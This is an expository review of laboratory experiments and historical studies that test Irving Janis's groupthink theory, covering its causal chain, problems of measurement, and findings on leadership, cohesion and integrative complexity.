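# Empirical tests of groupthink: laboratory experiments and studies of historical decisions

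## What Janis's groupthink theory predicts and what counts as a test

Groupthink is a theory of why groups of capable people sometimes make bad decisions. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, introduced it in a magazine article in 1971 and in a book, *Victims of Groupthink*, in 1972. He argued that members of a close-knit group under pressure can come to care more about agreeing than about assessing their options realistically. They settle early on one course, explain away warnings and keep their doubts to themselves.

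According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, Janis got the idea from reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed landing of Cuban exiles that the CIA planned and President Kennedy approved. He wondered how Kennedy and his advisers could have accepted so poor a plan, and he suggested in a seminar on small groups that they might have behaved much like the groups of ordinary citizens he studied. The word caught on quickly and was in a Webster's dictionary by 1975, but research was slower. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) put the number of empirical studies at fewer than two dozen, or about one a year.

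### The causal chain

In Janis's theory, certain conditions, called antecedents, lead a group to strive for agreement, which he called concurrence-seeking. This produces eight symptoms, which lead to seven defects in how the group decides, and the defects make a good outcome less likely. Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the whole sequence, following a diagram that Janis published with Leon Mann in 1977.

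The seven antecedents fall into three groups. The first contains only cohesion, roughly what binds members to the group. The second contains four structural faults of the organization: insulation, no tradition of impartial leadership, no norms requiring methodical procedures, and members who share a social background and an ideology. The third, a provocative situational context, contains two kinds of stress. External stress arises when the group faces a threatened loss and has little hope of finding a better answer than the leader's. Internal stress arises when a recent failure, a task that seems too hard, or a choice with no morally acceptable option temporarily lowers the members' self-esteem.

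Janis held that groupthink requires at least moderate cohesion, so if a loosely knit committee decides badly, the cause is something else. He did not think cohesion was sufficient, and a close-knit committee may decide well. In *Groupthink*, an early draft of the 1971 article, Janis wrote that not all cohesive groups suffer from groupthink. He thought that a group with well-defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could probably do better than any individual working alone. His "main principle" was that the danger of groupthink rises with the members' amiability and esprit de corps.

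His draft illustrates each of the eight symptoms, mostly from the Kennedy and Johnson administrations:

- Illusion of invulnerability: when his intelligence chief reported losing radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers, Admiral Kimmel at Pearl Harbor joked that they could be rounding Diamond Head, in Honolulu.
- Collective rationalization: some of Johnson's policymakers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring North Vietnam to peace talks. Asked what would happen if they did not, the answer was another four weeks.
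- Belief in the group's inherent morality: Senator Fulbright put his misgivings about the Cuban invasion to Kennedy's team, and the president went on to the next item without asking for reactions.
- Stereotypes of outsiders: the same team assumed that Castro's army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade of exiles.
- Pressure on dissenters: Johnson greeted a doubting aide, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing."
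- Self-censorship: Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy adviser, objected to the invasion in a memorandum but raised only a few timid questions in the meetings.
- Illusion of unanimity: Kennedy and his secretaries of state and defense held widely different assumptions about the invasion plan, while the meetings had an air of consensus.
- Self-appointed mindguards, who shield the group from unwelcome information: Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and that he should push no further.

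Symptoms are beliefs that members hold or things they do to one another, while decision defects are failures in handling the problem. The group considers too few alternatives and objectives. It does not re-examine the option it first preferred or the ones it rejected. It searches poorly for information, favors information that supports its choice, and makes no contingency plans.

Janis explained all this as a shared effort to maintain self-esteem and composure while being responsible for a grave decision. An illusion of invulnerability eases anxiety about risk, and a belief in the group's morality wards off guilt. He also distinguished two reasons why people fall in line. One is fear that the group will punish dissent, which he expected to fade as a group grows more cohesive, because members who feel accepted feel free to speak. The other is an inner reluctance to create disunity, which inclines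 members to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, and he expected this to grow with cohesion. Cohesion should therefore make members more willing to object for one reason and less willing for the other. An experimenter who only counts objections will record the net effect, which could be close to zero.

### The cases behind the theory

Janis built the 1972 version from six American policy decisions. Four were fiascoes: the failure to prepare for an attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, the decision to send troops into North Korea in 1950, the Bay of Pigs invasion, and the escalation of the Vietnam War from 1964 to 1967. The other two, both well made, were the Marshall Plan for European recovery and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. In the 1982 second edition, he added Watergate, the Nixon White House's cover-up of its part in a burglary at the Democratic Party's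 headquarters.

Janis derived the symptoms, and some of the antecedents and consequences, by contrasting the fiascoes with the successes, as Esser (1998) recounts in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. This is a reasonable way to find a theory, but the same cases cannot then confirm it, because Janis fitted the list of symptoms to them, and it would match them even if it were wrong about every other group. Watergate is not an independent check either. Janis used it to see how far the theory reached, but he also drew two further antecedents from it, the members' shared ideology and high stress from external threats. He acknowledged the method's limits, describing historical material as useful for "hypothesis construction", and wanted controlled experiments to sort out cause and effect.

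Choosing cases because they failed also makes it hard to tell whether a symptom is linked to failure. If an investigator finds self-censorship in eighteen of twenty disastrous decisions, it may still be just as common in successful ones. Aldag and Fuller warn of this illusory correlation. They also cite evidence of hindsight bias, in which people who learn that a group did badly infer that it worked badly. Janis partly addresses the selection problem by including two successes. The missile crisis is the better of them because Kennedy's group had essentially the same members as at the Bay of Pigs, so a difference in talent can hardly explain the different results. But two cases are few, and Janis knew how every decision had turned out before he judged how the group had deliberated.

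### What a tester has to choose

Researchers who want new evidence must first decide how much of the causal chain to test. Seven antecedents, each either present or absent, make 128 combinations. Testing ten groups of four people for each combination would require 5,120 participants. In 1993 Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tested the full model. Experimenters have usually tested two antecedents at a time and looked for a few effects.

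Researchers then have to turn the theory's terms into conditions they can create or observe. Turner and Pratkanis complain that the theory gives little guidance on this, which leaves researchers to pick their own measures and argue about them afterwards. Janis, for example, used "threat" to mean the fear of failure and of a blow to self-esteem. Most experimenters created it by giving students a case about an organization in crisis, but Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues objected in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992) that such a crisis has few personal consequences for the students. They instead told some groups that a camera was filming them and that campus and corporate classes would watch the tapes of groups that functioned badly. Even then, researchers need a manipulation check, which measures whether participants felt threatened. Researchers working from historical records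 cannot create these conditions and have to judge from memoirs and minutes whether a leader was impartial or a group insulated.

Symptoms of groupthink are hard to observe in either setting because most are private beliefs or acts, so Esser recommends asking members about themselves. But members affected by groupthink may not know it. Turner and colleagues recall Janis's account of how Johnson's circle let a doubter speak as long as he did not challenge the group's basic assumptions. Members of such a group would sincerely report that it tolerated dissent.

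The tester must also decide whether to measure the group's process or the quality of its decision. Real-world outcomes are a poor measure of either. Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, point out that a sound process only makes success more likely, because luck and execution also affect the outcome. If the execution fails, the result is a fiasco however carefully the group decided. Stephen Gerras, a retired colonel teaching at the U.S. Army War College, told the Yale Alumni Magazine that a bad decision may come from missing information, bad intelligence or wrong assumptions rather than groupthink.

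Experimenters can score a group's decision on a laboratory task objectively, without luck affecting the result. In one popular exercise, Lost at Sea, groups rank the items left after a fire aboard ship by their value for survival, and the experimenter compares their ranking with one by experts. Esser finds the task less than ideal because participants only rank the options they are given and never have to think of their own. Such groups can hardly show the first defect on Janis's list, which is surveying too few alternatives. An open-ended problem allows this defect to appear, but someone then has to judge how good each answer is, and judges disagree.

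### Combinations of causes, and three ways to read them

If cohesion is necessary but not sufficient for groupthink, its effect depends on which other conditions are present. The invented figures below illustrate this for an experiment on cohesion and threat. Each is an average decision-quality score out of ten.

| | Low threat | High threat |
|---|---|---|
| Low cohesion | 6 | 6 |
| High cohesion | 6 | 2 |

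A main effect is a factor's average effect across the levels of the other factors. Averaged over low and high threat, groups with low cohesion score 6 and groups with high cohesion score 4, so cohesion has a main effect of minus two points. Threat also has a main effect of minus two points. But cohesion makes no difference when threat is low and lowers the score by four points when threat is high. When the effect of one factor depends on the level of another in this way, the two factors interact.

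Turner and colleagues found that Janis's writings allow three readings, which predict different results when only some of the antecedents are present. On the strict reading, decisions suffer only when all the antecedents are present, as in the table. On the additive reading, each antecedent makes decisions a little worse. The scores might then be 6 with neither factor, 4 with either one alone and 2 with both. Both main effects are again minus two, but there is no interaction, so a researcher who reported only main effects could not tell the strict reading from the additive one.

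On the liberal reading, each combination of conditions has its own consequences. Cohesion alone may help, since cohesive groups are better at reaching goals they accept, and threat alone may make people try harder, but together they may produce groupthink. A group with neither lacks motivation, and Janis suggested that its members may bargain to win instead of solving the problem. Invented scores for this pattern would be 3 with neither factor, 6 with either alone and 3 with both. Both main effects are then zero, so anyone who looked only at averages would conclude that cohesion and threat do not matter. Groups with neither condition can help distinguish the liberal reading from the strict and additive ones, because they should decide well on those two readings but not on the liberal one.

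Turner and Pratkanis wrote in 1998 that no published study supported the strict or the additive reading and that the liberal one fitted the evidence better. But the liberal reading allows every combination of antecedents to have its own effect, so almost any result will fit it unless the researcher says beforehand what each combination should do. Turner and colleagues did so for decision quality, using earlier research on cohesion and on threat. The strict reading is also hard to refute, because it requires all seven antecedents. If an experiment with only two of them doesn't produce the predicted effect, a defender can always blame a missing one. A failed test therefore leaves open whether the theory was wrong or the test was badly made.

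### How many symptoms are enough

A similar dispute concerns the symptoms. Aldag and Fuller distinguish a strong interpretation, in which the parts of the model form one set and follow from one another in Janis's order, from a weak one, in which some of the parts are enough and the order is only suggestive. They reject the weak interpretation, and Janis's own writing supports them. In 1989 he wrote that an investigator must find "practically all the symptoms," not just a few, as well as the antecedents and decision defects. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, goes further and reads Janis as requiring all the symptoms.

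The case for strictness is that ordinary groups show many of the signs too. Most groups that solve problems feel some pressure to agree and some confidence in their choice, and Janis acknowledged that any in-group may show occasional symptoms. Aldag and Fuller think mindguards and self-censorship distinguish groupthink from normal group behavior better than pressure and confidence do.

James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, took the other side in 1989. They treated groupthink as a syndrome that an investigator can recognize by its overall pattern, even if some elements are missing. Esser later added that some symptoms cannot arise in some settings. A group with no enemy has nobody to stereotype, and a mindguard has nothing to keep out if there is no outside information. In practice, Janis was closer to this view than his 1989 rule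 might suggest. He considered Watergate his best example, yet by Esser's tally he found only seven of the eight symptoms there. Some allowance for missing symptoms therefore seems fair. But nobody has said how much of the pattern must be present, and an investigator who decides that after reading the evidence can find groupthink nearly anywhere.

Both sides also assume that the symptoms occur together. Choi and Kim's survey of 108 employees in 30 corporate teams about a recent crisis gives reason to doubt this. Answers about six of the symptoms were so weakly related that the combined scale had a reliability of .25, while the study's other scales reached at least .70. The items split into two clusters. Teams that reported more pressure on dissenters, rationalization and self-censorship also reported more decision defects (a correlation of .44), as Janis would expect. Teams that felt more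 invulnerable, moral and unanimous reported fewer defects and better performance (a correlation of .47 with performance). The split is tentative because the survey relied on people's own recollections and asked only one question per symptom, and the second cluster was itself unreliable. If it holds, a simple count of symptoms combines some that are associated with more defects and others that are associated with fewer.

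Researchers who agree on the data can still disagree about whether it supports the theory if they apply different standards. In 2000 the management researcher Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predicted relationships in one experiment. Two matched the predictions, and seven were statistically significant in the wrong direction. Park concluded that Janis's predictions were "only partially correct." Aldag considers the same results damning.

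## Testing groupthink in the laboratory

Unlike Janis, experimenters can form groups from similar people, expose only some of the groups to a condition that, according to the theory, leads to bad decisions, and see whether those groups behave differently. In 1998, Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies of groupthink. The early ones mostly varied cohesion along with either the leader's style or the instructions for discussion. Nearly every researcher chose a new task, which makes the results hard to combine.

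### Flowers and the school crisis

Flowers ran the first experiment in 1977, predicting that cohesion and leadership style would interact, with discussion suffering most when a group was cohesive and its leader pressed for a particular solution. According to Rajakumar's undergraduate thesis, *Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed* (2019), Flowers formed 120 students at Indiana and Syracuse universities into 40 groups of three and gave each group a trained leader. In the cohesive condition, the leaders recruited their own acquaintances, while in the other the members were strangers.

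Flowers told "open" leaders to withhold their opinion until everyone else had spoken, to have the group discuss each possible solution, and to stress that all viewpoints mattered. "Closed" leaders, whom later researchers call directive, had to state their preference at the start, avoid encouraging discussion of every option, and stress that the group should agree.

Each group then had 30 minutes to play the administrators of a school where an aging teacher could no longer keep order in class. Every member had a role, and some relevant facts were each known to only one member. The others could learn such a fact only if that member mentioned it, so Flowers could measure from the tapes how much of the available information each group used.

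Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions, used fewer facts and rated their leader as more influential. Whether the members were friends or strangers made almost no difference. Flowers suggested that cohesion might have to be dropped from the theory as a critical variable, a proposal that Aldag and Fuller call diametrically opposed to Janis's view.

The result is awkward for Janis because, by his definition, a poor discussion among strangers is not groupthink. Flowers found that leadership affected discussion even in groups that were not close-knit, but did not assess the quality of the groups' decisions.

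### Courtright and the recruitment problem

In 1978, Courtright studied 96 first-year students at the University of Iowa in groups of four. The groups first discussed an unrelated topic and filled in a questionnaire. To create cohesive groups, Courtright kept some groups together and told them that their answers showed they were highly compatible. Courtright moved the other students to new groups. Aldag and Fuller report that these students were told they would probably not like each other, but Rajakumar reports that they were told only that no good match was available. The manipulation check showed that members of the cohesive groups felt closer.

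Every group had 25 minutes to decide how best to recruit new students to the university, but the instructions came in three versions. "Freed" groups were told that they had plenty of time, that arguing is the best way to solve a problem, and that they should come up with many solutions. "Limited" groups were told that time was short and that they needed to cooperate. The remaining groups were told only that they had 25 minutes.

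Coders counted each member's proposed solutions, statements of agreement and statements of disagreement. Five raters judged the groups' answers on effectiveness, feasibility, creativity, significance and competence. The only statistically significant difference was that, among groups with the limited instructions, the cohesive ones disagreed less. Their solutions were not significantly worse, but Courtright still wrote that Janis's theory was "essentially correct."

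That verdict goes well beyond the evidence. The one significant result is the kind Janis would expect, because cohesion mattered in combination with another condition. But the limited groups had instructions to cooperate, so the result may only mean that people who think they are compatible follow such instructions more readily. It also concerns concurrence-seeking, which comes near the start of Janis's causal chain, and Courtright found no sign that it led to fewer or worse solutions. The result could also be due to chance. Testing cohesion, instructions and their interaction on four outcomes takes twelve tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 46 percent chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5 percent level.

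The lack of a difference in quality is equally weak evidence against Janis. Courtright had 24 groups in six conditions, about four in each. Esser also notes that the average agreement among the raters ranged from .50 to .76, where 1 would be perfect. With so few groups and such rough scores, Courtright could have detected only a very large difference.

### Cohesion in the later experiments

Callaway and Esser (1984) varied group cohesion and decision procedures. To vary cohesion, they gave students a sham personality questionnaire, then told some that they matched their fellow members and others that no match had been possible. In half of the conditions, groups also received written advice to explore all possible solutions and question possible decisions. The groups then worked on the Lost at Sea ranking task and a horse-trading problem.

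The planned analysis produced no significant effects. Callaway and Esser then reclassified the groups as low, medium or high in cohesion, based on members' reports about their group. On the Lost at Sea task, medium-cohesion groups made the best decisions. Highly cohesive groups without the advice tended to make the worst decisions, and they disagreed least.

This looks much like groupthink, but the regrouping gives up the main advantage of an experiment. In the planned analysis, the experimenters had decided which groups would be cohesive. The new one classified groups by how close their members said they felt after the tasks. A smooth, uncritical discussion may make members feel close, so the lack of disagreement could have produced the cohesion. Callaway and Esser also turned to this analysis only after the first had failed, and it worked for only one of the two tasks. They argued that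 the horse-trading problem was unsuitable because its single correct answer becomes obvious at once, which is plausible but is also an explanation after the fact.

The next year, working with Marriott, they told all 28 groups that their members were compatible and varied how dominant the members were. Procedures again made no difference to decision quality. Groups of dominant people made better decisions on the Lost at Sea task, disagreed more and reported less anxiety. That fits Janis's idea that groupthink relieves stress, if dominant people find disagreement less stressful. Dominant people may also simply have been more willing to defend a good answer.

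Two other experiments used teams whose members already knew each other. Leana (1985) compared cohesive groups of undergraduates, who had worked together on class projects for a semester, with groups she formed at random, using 208 students in all. Each group decided in what order a company should lay off six employees. As in Flowers's experiment, each member held facts that the others lacked. Members of the cohesive groups shared more of these facts, contrary to what Janis's theory implies about self-censorship.

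Moorhead and Montanari (1986) studied 45 teams of business students who had competed in a management simulation for three months. They measured cohesion, insulation, leadership, symptoms and defects by questionnaire, without assigning teams to conditions, and used path analysis, a statistical method, to estimate a series of proposed causal links between them. Because all the data came from one point in time, they had to assume the direction of each link. Here too, cohesive teams reported less self-censorship. They also considered more alternatives, and both findings contradict the theory. Turner and colleagues later found less self-censorship in cohesive groups as well, so the result has appeared in both established and new teams, and in both observed behavior and members' own reports.

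Reviewers disagree about another of Moorhead and Montanari's results, on dissent. Aldag and Fuller write that cohesion had "a positive impact on dissent" and list this among the findings that contradicted Janis. Esser writes that cohesive teams discouraged dissent more, and counts the result in Janis's favor. Esser is right, because Moorhead and Montanari called their scale "Discouraged Dissent," and Rajakumar describes it as covering pressure on dissenters and a negative view of them. A positive link with cohesion therefore means that dissenters met more resistance in the cohesive teams, as Janis's theory predicts.

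In the corrected results, members of cohesive teams self-censored less but put more pressure on those who disagreed. These findings are compatible, since people who speak freely give others more dissent to object to. But they do not match groupthink as Janis described it, where pressure and self-censorship go together.

Moorhead and Montanari's experiment is also the only laboratory test of insulation in Esser's review. More insulated teams considered fewer alternatives and performed worse, as Janis would expect, but they also felt less invulnerable and consulted experts more often. As Choi and Kim point out, none of the symptoms or decision defects significantly affected performance, so the experiment did not support the later part of the causal chain.

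### The leadership effect and whether it is true by definition

The most consistent experimental results concern leadership. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders proposed and discussed fewer solutions than groups whose leaders encouraged participation. They also tended to adopt the leader's choice, although members privately agreed with it less. Leana's students seem to have gone along without being persuaded, which does not fit the inner reluctance to create disunity that Janis emphasized.

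In *Testing the groupthink model*, Ahlfinger and Esser (2001) compared groups whose leaders promoted their own preferred solution with groups whose leaders did not. Groups with promotional leaders showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and reached a decision faster. Whether members were predisposed to conform made no difference. Richardson's 1994 study, summarized in Esser's earlier review, tested the same two factors and found very similar results. The two are probably reports of one experiment, so they should not be counted as separate support.

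The pattern also appeared among non-students. For *Groupthink in decision making* (1980), Kyle recruited 192 government and corporate staff, who tried in groups of four to solve two social problems of the day in Canada, immigration and capital punishment. Kyle varied leadership, cohesion and stress. The results did not support groupthink theory, but leadership style had the dominant influence on the group's atmosphere and the quality of its decision-making.

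Aldag and Fuller agree that directive leadership is the best-supported antecedent, but they doubt that the finding means much. They argue that a leader who promotes one view and does not allow open exploration of others will, almost by definition, leave the group with an incomplete survey of alternatives. The cause and the effect overlap in meaning, so they would be expected to occur together.

The objection is strong for the number of solutions. Flowers told closed leaders not to encourage discussion of every option and then counted the options. A lower count shows that the leaders followed their instructions and that the groups let them. Leana's count of solutions has the same weakness, because her directive leaders were supposed to state a preference first and press for a quick decision.

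But other findings do not follow so directly from the definition:

- Flowers's closed leaders had no instruction to suppress facts, yet their groups used fewer of them. A shorter discussion might account for part of this.
- Fodor and Smith (1982) did not train their leaders in any style. They chose them by their scores on a personality measure of the need for power. Groups whose leaders scored high shared less information and considered fewer proposals, as Esser reports. A prize for the best-performing group, which was meant to create cohesion, had no effect.
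- In Moorhead and Montanari's teams, where leaders had emerged without the researchers' influence, groups with promotional leaders considered more alternatives. If the link were purely a matter of definition, it could not have come out reversed.

Aldag and Fuller's objection therefore applies least to the finding that groups under directive or power-seeking leaders share less information. Flowers, Fodor and Smith, and Ahlfinger and Esser all found this, but Leana found that leadership style made no significant difference to how many facts her students withheld. Reviewers have mostly recorded which differences were statistically significant and not how large they were, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

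There is much less evidence that directive leaders make the final decision worse. Flowers did not measure quality, and Leana's layoff problem had no agreed answer. Moorhead and Montanari found no noticeable effect of leadership on team performance. Richardson measured decision quality, but Esser does not list it among the five significant effects of leadership. Kyle's result is the main exception. A leader who cuts discussion short may still be promoting a good solution.

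### Tasks and symptom measures

Part of the difficulty is that tasks with a clear standard of quality tend to be poor imitations of the decisions Janis studied. Experimenters dealt with this trade-off in different ways:

| Experiment | Task | How researchers judged quality |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | Decide what to do about a teacher who cannot keep order | They did not |
| Courtright | Find the best way to recruit students | Five raters, average agreement .50 to .76 |
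| Callaway and Esser | Rank survival items; solve a horse-trading problem | Comparison with expert rankings or the correct answer |
| Leana | Rank six employees for layoff | No expert ranking available |
| Kyle | Propose policies on immigration and capital punishment | Experts in immigration and law rated the proposals |
| Turner and colleagues | Raise the output of a work group that an aging member slows down | Two raters with a fixed coding scheme, agreement .85 |

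The agreement of .85 suggests that raters with a detailed scheme can score an open-ended task reliably. It shows that two people apply the scheme similarly, but not that the scheme rewards the right things.

Researchers must also choose how to measure the symptoms. Observing behavior is more objective than asking members about it. The best example comes from the experiments of Flowers, Leana, and Fodor and Smith, which divided facts among the members so that an observer could check whether a member had mentioned a particular fact. However, a member may leave out a fact for reasons other than groupthink, such as thinking it unimportant or running out of time. The method also captures only one of the eight symptoms.

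Questionnaires can cover all eight symptoms, but the available ones measure them poorly. Moorhead and Montanari wrote 24 items for the eight symptoms and found that the answers from 197 people formed only four clusters. The reliability of the resulting scales ranged from .55 to .77. Reliability is how consistently the items meant to measure one thing agree with each other, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

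Richardson used the Groupthink Index, a commercial questionnaire for management training with five items per symptom. According to Esser, the answers of 284 people gave the total score a reliability of .70, while the scores for single symptoms ranged from .02 to .46. A score with a reliability of .02 is almost entirely measurement error. Even the .70 does not show that the items are closely related, because reliability rises with the number of items, and forty items can reach .70 with an average correlation of only about .055 between any two of them.

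Low scale reliability limits what the leadership experiments can show about individual symptoms. Richardson's groups with directive leaders had a higher total symptom score and higher scores for self-censorship and mindguarding. The total is usable as a rough indicator, but the scales for those two symptoms had a reliability of at most .46, so they are weak evidence that directive leadership produces those symptoms in particular.

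Esser suspects that the wording of the Groupthink Index is part of the problem. Its questions are about the other group members, whereas he recommends asking people about themselves. But when he analyzed Richardson's data, he found three clusters, one about staying objective, one about encouraging debate, and one about trusting the majority and pressing dissenters. These do not match Janis's eight symptoms, and better wording would not help if the eight symptoms are not distinct.

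### What student groups can show about governments

Aldag and Fuller wrote in 1993 that the experiments had relied exclusively on students making hypothetical or simulated decisions. Kyle's government and corporate staff are an exception. Leadership again mattered most in their groups, so the use of students probably did not produce the leadership effect. But Kyle's groups were still solving problems for a researcher, with nothing at stake if the solution was poor.

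The experiments' lack of real stakes and shared history is harder to dismiss. A cabinet member who contradicts a president may lose influence or a job, whereas a student who contradicts a trained leader risks only thirty minutes of awkwardness. Flowers recognized this and proposed adding the leader's power over the members to the theory. Laboratory experiments might therefore understate a directive leader's effect on a real government. They might also overstate it, because senior officials have expertise, staff and allies, and can raise an objection again the next day.

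Longer simulations reduce the gap somewhat. Gladstein and Reilly (1985) had 24 groups of business students run companies for six days in a game called Tycoon and face events such as natural disasters and changes in government policy. According to Rajakumar, the groups reported more stress and more restricted information processing when an event threatened larger financial losses. Cutting the time for a decision from three hours to 45 minutes had no clear effect. These results support Janis's emphasis on threat more than on haste, though they come from the players' own answers to a questionnaire.

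The experiments can show that a condition changes how a small group deliberates. If directive leadership restricts the flow of information even among strangers who owe the leader nothing, the effect does not depend on the peculiarities of the White House. A null result is weaker evidence, because a few minutes of false feedback about compatibility may create too little cohesion to matter. Historical studies are needed to show how often real governments have such leadership and whether it harms their decisions. *Antecedents of groupthink* (1996), an analysis of 19 Cold War crises, also identifies the lack of a tradition of impartial leadership as one of five key antecedents.

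## Testing groupthink on historical decisions

Most historical studies of groupthink use Janis's method, in which an investigator reads about one bad decision and looks for the antecedents and symptoms. In 1986, Hensley and Griffin tried to guard against selective use of evidence when they studied Kent State University's decision to build a gymnasium annex on part of the site where National Guardsmen had shot students in 1970. According to Esser, Hensley and Griffin required at least two examples of each antecedent or symptom, never used the same example twice, and dropped evidence from one source if another source disputed it. They still concluded that the trustees had fallen into groupthink, but they had no well-made decision for comparison. Other researchers compared several decisions or quantified the historical record.

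### Public statements in five crises

In 1979, the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared public statements by American presidents and secretaries of state in five crises. Janis had already classified three as groupthink (North Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and two as not groupthink (the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis). Esser's text implies that there were seven cases, but his table lists five, as do Aldag and Fuller. Five must be right, because the other two would be Pearl Harbor, where the main decision-maker was an admiral, and Watergate, which Janis did not analyze until 1982.

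Tetlock derived three predictions from Janis's symptoms of groupthink. Leaders who rationalize should discuss the issues in simpler terms, leaders who believe in their own group should speak more favorably of the United States and its allies, and leaders who stereotype outsiders should speak more harshly of the Communist states and their allies.

To measure simplicity, Tetlock scored the statements for integrative complexity, on a scale from 1 to 7. The score depends on how a passage is reasoned, whatever position it takes. Some invented sentences about Korea show the difference:

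- "Everyone agrees that we must cross the parallel" would score 1, because it recognizes only one point of view.
- "Crossing could unite Korea, but it might also bring in China" would score about 3, because it accepts two considerations as legitimate without connecting them.
- "The farther north we go, the more we gain and the likelier China is to fight, so we should stop where the risk outweighs the gain" would score higher, because it connects the two through a trade-off.

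Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, describe the usual procedure for historical texts. One researcher picks paragraphs at random and removes anything that identifies the speaker or the occasion, and others score them blind. Coders qualify once they agree with an expert 85 percent of the time or their scores correlate at .85 with the expert's. Some subjects, such as missiles in Cuba, are hard to disguise, and a coder who recognizes the historical context may still be influenced by it.

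As Tetlock predicted, speakers in the groupthink crises reasoned more simply and spoke more favorably of their own side. Contrary to his third prediction, they were not significantly more negative about their opponents. Tetlock wrote that the findings "converge impressively" with Janis's case studies and suggested that public statements may be too insensitive to show differences in how leaders view an enemy. That is plausible, since a president had reason to denounce communism in any Cold War crisis. If so, public statements may also be a poor guide to how leaders reasoned.

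*Assessing integrative complexity at a distance* (Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock, 2003) addresses the problem that a leader may simplify a speech to signal firmness, or add qualifications to seem reasonable. Of five studies that compared public with private material, three found no difference in complexity. The other two found a difference, and one of them examined Kennedy's inner circle during the missile crisis, which is one of Tetlock's two comparison cases. Speechwriters seem to matter less, since a study of Canadian prime ministers found the same average complexity in prepared and spontaneous speeches.

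Walker and Watson (1994), in *Integrative Complexity and British Decisions during the Munich and Polish Crises*, scored the integrative complexity of what Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain said inside the British cabinet in 1938 and 1939, along with British messages to Germany. Suedfeld and his co-authors report that complexity rose as the British leaders moved from groupthink to a process in which advisers argued for competing policies. This suggests that Tetlock's result did not reflect only public rhetoric. However, complexity also varied with Britain's strategy toward Germany, so the way the group worked was not the only influence.

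The approach of war could also explain Tetlock's result. In an earlier study, Suedfeld and Tetlock found that leaders' complexity fell as the crises before the First World War and the Korean War peaked, but held steady or rose in crises that ended peacefully, including the one over Cuba. Tetlock's three groupthink cases were all decisions to start or widen a military campaign, and his other two cases were not. Five crises are too few to separate the effect of groupthink from that of impending war. Dean Rusk, secretary of state in three of the five, spoke with about the same complexity in groupthink and non-groupthink crises, although his complexity should have been lower in the groupthink crises if groupthink simplified the thinking of everyone in the group.

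### Sorting historians' accounts

For *Assessing political group dynamics* (1992), Tetlock, Peterson and three colleagues turned from what leaders had said to what historians had written about them. They studied ten decisions. Seven were Janis's own, and three were failures that Janis had named as likely examples of groupthink without analyzing them in depth:

- the Chamberlain government's appeasement of Nazi Germany
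- President Ford's military operation in 1975 to recover the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodian forces had seized
- President Carter's failed attempt in 1980 to rescue American hostages in Iran.

The researchers gathered books and articles about each decision. For each account, a coder carried out a Q-sort, arranging a fixed set of statements about the group from least to most characteristic. The coder had to adopt the view of the historian who wrote the account. *The Group Dynamics Q-Sort in Organizational Research* (Peterson, Owens and Martorana, 1999) describes a 100-statement version for organizations.

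The researchers also prepared "ideal" sorts, which arranged the statements to describe a perfect example of groupthink, of vigilant decision-making, and of several other good and bad ways to decide. They then correlated each case's sort with each ideal sort. The invented example below uses five statements, ranked from 1 (least characteristic) to 5 (most).

| Statement | Historian's account | Ideal groupthink | Ideal vigilance |
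|---|---|---|---|
| The leader states a preference early | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Members keep doubts to themselves | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Members like one another | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The group looks for unwelcome information | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| The group compares several options | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The account correlates at .80 with ideal groupthink and at −.90 with ideal vigilance, so it describes a group much closer to groupthink. Coders never have to say whether groupthink occurred. They also can't mark every symptom as present, because ranking one statement higher means ranking another lower. But the correlation compares how the statements are ranked, not how strongly each one applied, so two groups can have identical sorts even if one suppressed far more dissent than the other.

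The results supported Janis's classification of his own cases. The five he had called groupthink resembled the groupthink ideal, with Watergate the best example, and the two he had called vigilant resembled the vigilant ideal. Appeasement also fitted groupthink, but the *Mayaguez* and Iran decisions did not. In a passage that Choi and Kim quote, the researchers wrote that policymakers in both showed "many more symptoms of vigilance than of groupthink," although the decisions had embarrassing results.

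In a 1984 narrative study, Smith had reached the opposite conclusion about Iran, finding all eight symptoms of groupthink. Esser considers the 1992 result more persuasive because Smith's analysis was more casual. Smith also did not examine the antecedents or the decision defects.

The two exceptions make the method more credible. Both decisions failed, and Janis had suggested that both were groupthink, yet the accounts described them as carefully considered. This counts against the idea that hindsight bias led the historians or the coders to infer a bad process merely from a bad result.

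Historians who wrote about famous cases such as the Bay of Pigs or Vietnam after Janis published his book in 1972 may well have read it, and an account shaped by his theory cannot independently confirm it. One remedy would be to analyze the accounts published before his book separately from the later ones.

### A causal model of ten cases

Tetlock and his colleagues also tested Janis's causal chain, using the program LISREL to fit a structural equation model, which estimates several proposed links at once. According to Esser's summary, structural and procedural faults, such as insulation and directive leadership, were strongly linked to concurrence-seeking, which was strongly linked to the symptoms of groupthink. The symptoms were in turn strongly linked to the decision defects. Cohesion and a provocative situation were only weakly linked to concurrence-seeking, and the researchers proposed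 a simpler model without those two factors.

The strong links are consistent with the laboratory finding that leadership matters more than cohesion. But ten decisions are very few for testing a model with this many links. With ten independent cases, even a single correlation must reach about .63 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so a moderate effect of cohesion or stress could easily go undetected. Treating each historian's account as a separate observation would enlarge the sample but not add independent cases, since three books about the Bay of Pigs describe the same decision.

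As in Moorhead and Montanari's path analysis, the direction of the links is an assumption. A group already bent on agreement might stop inviting outsiders and drop its usual procedures. Some of the faults would then be consequences of concurrence-seeking rather than causes of it.

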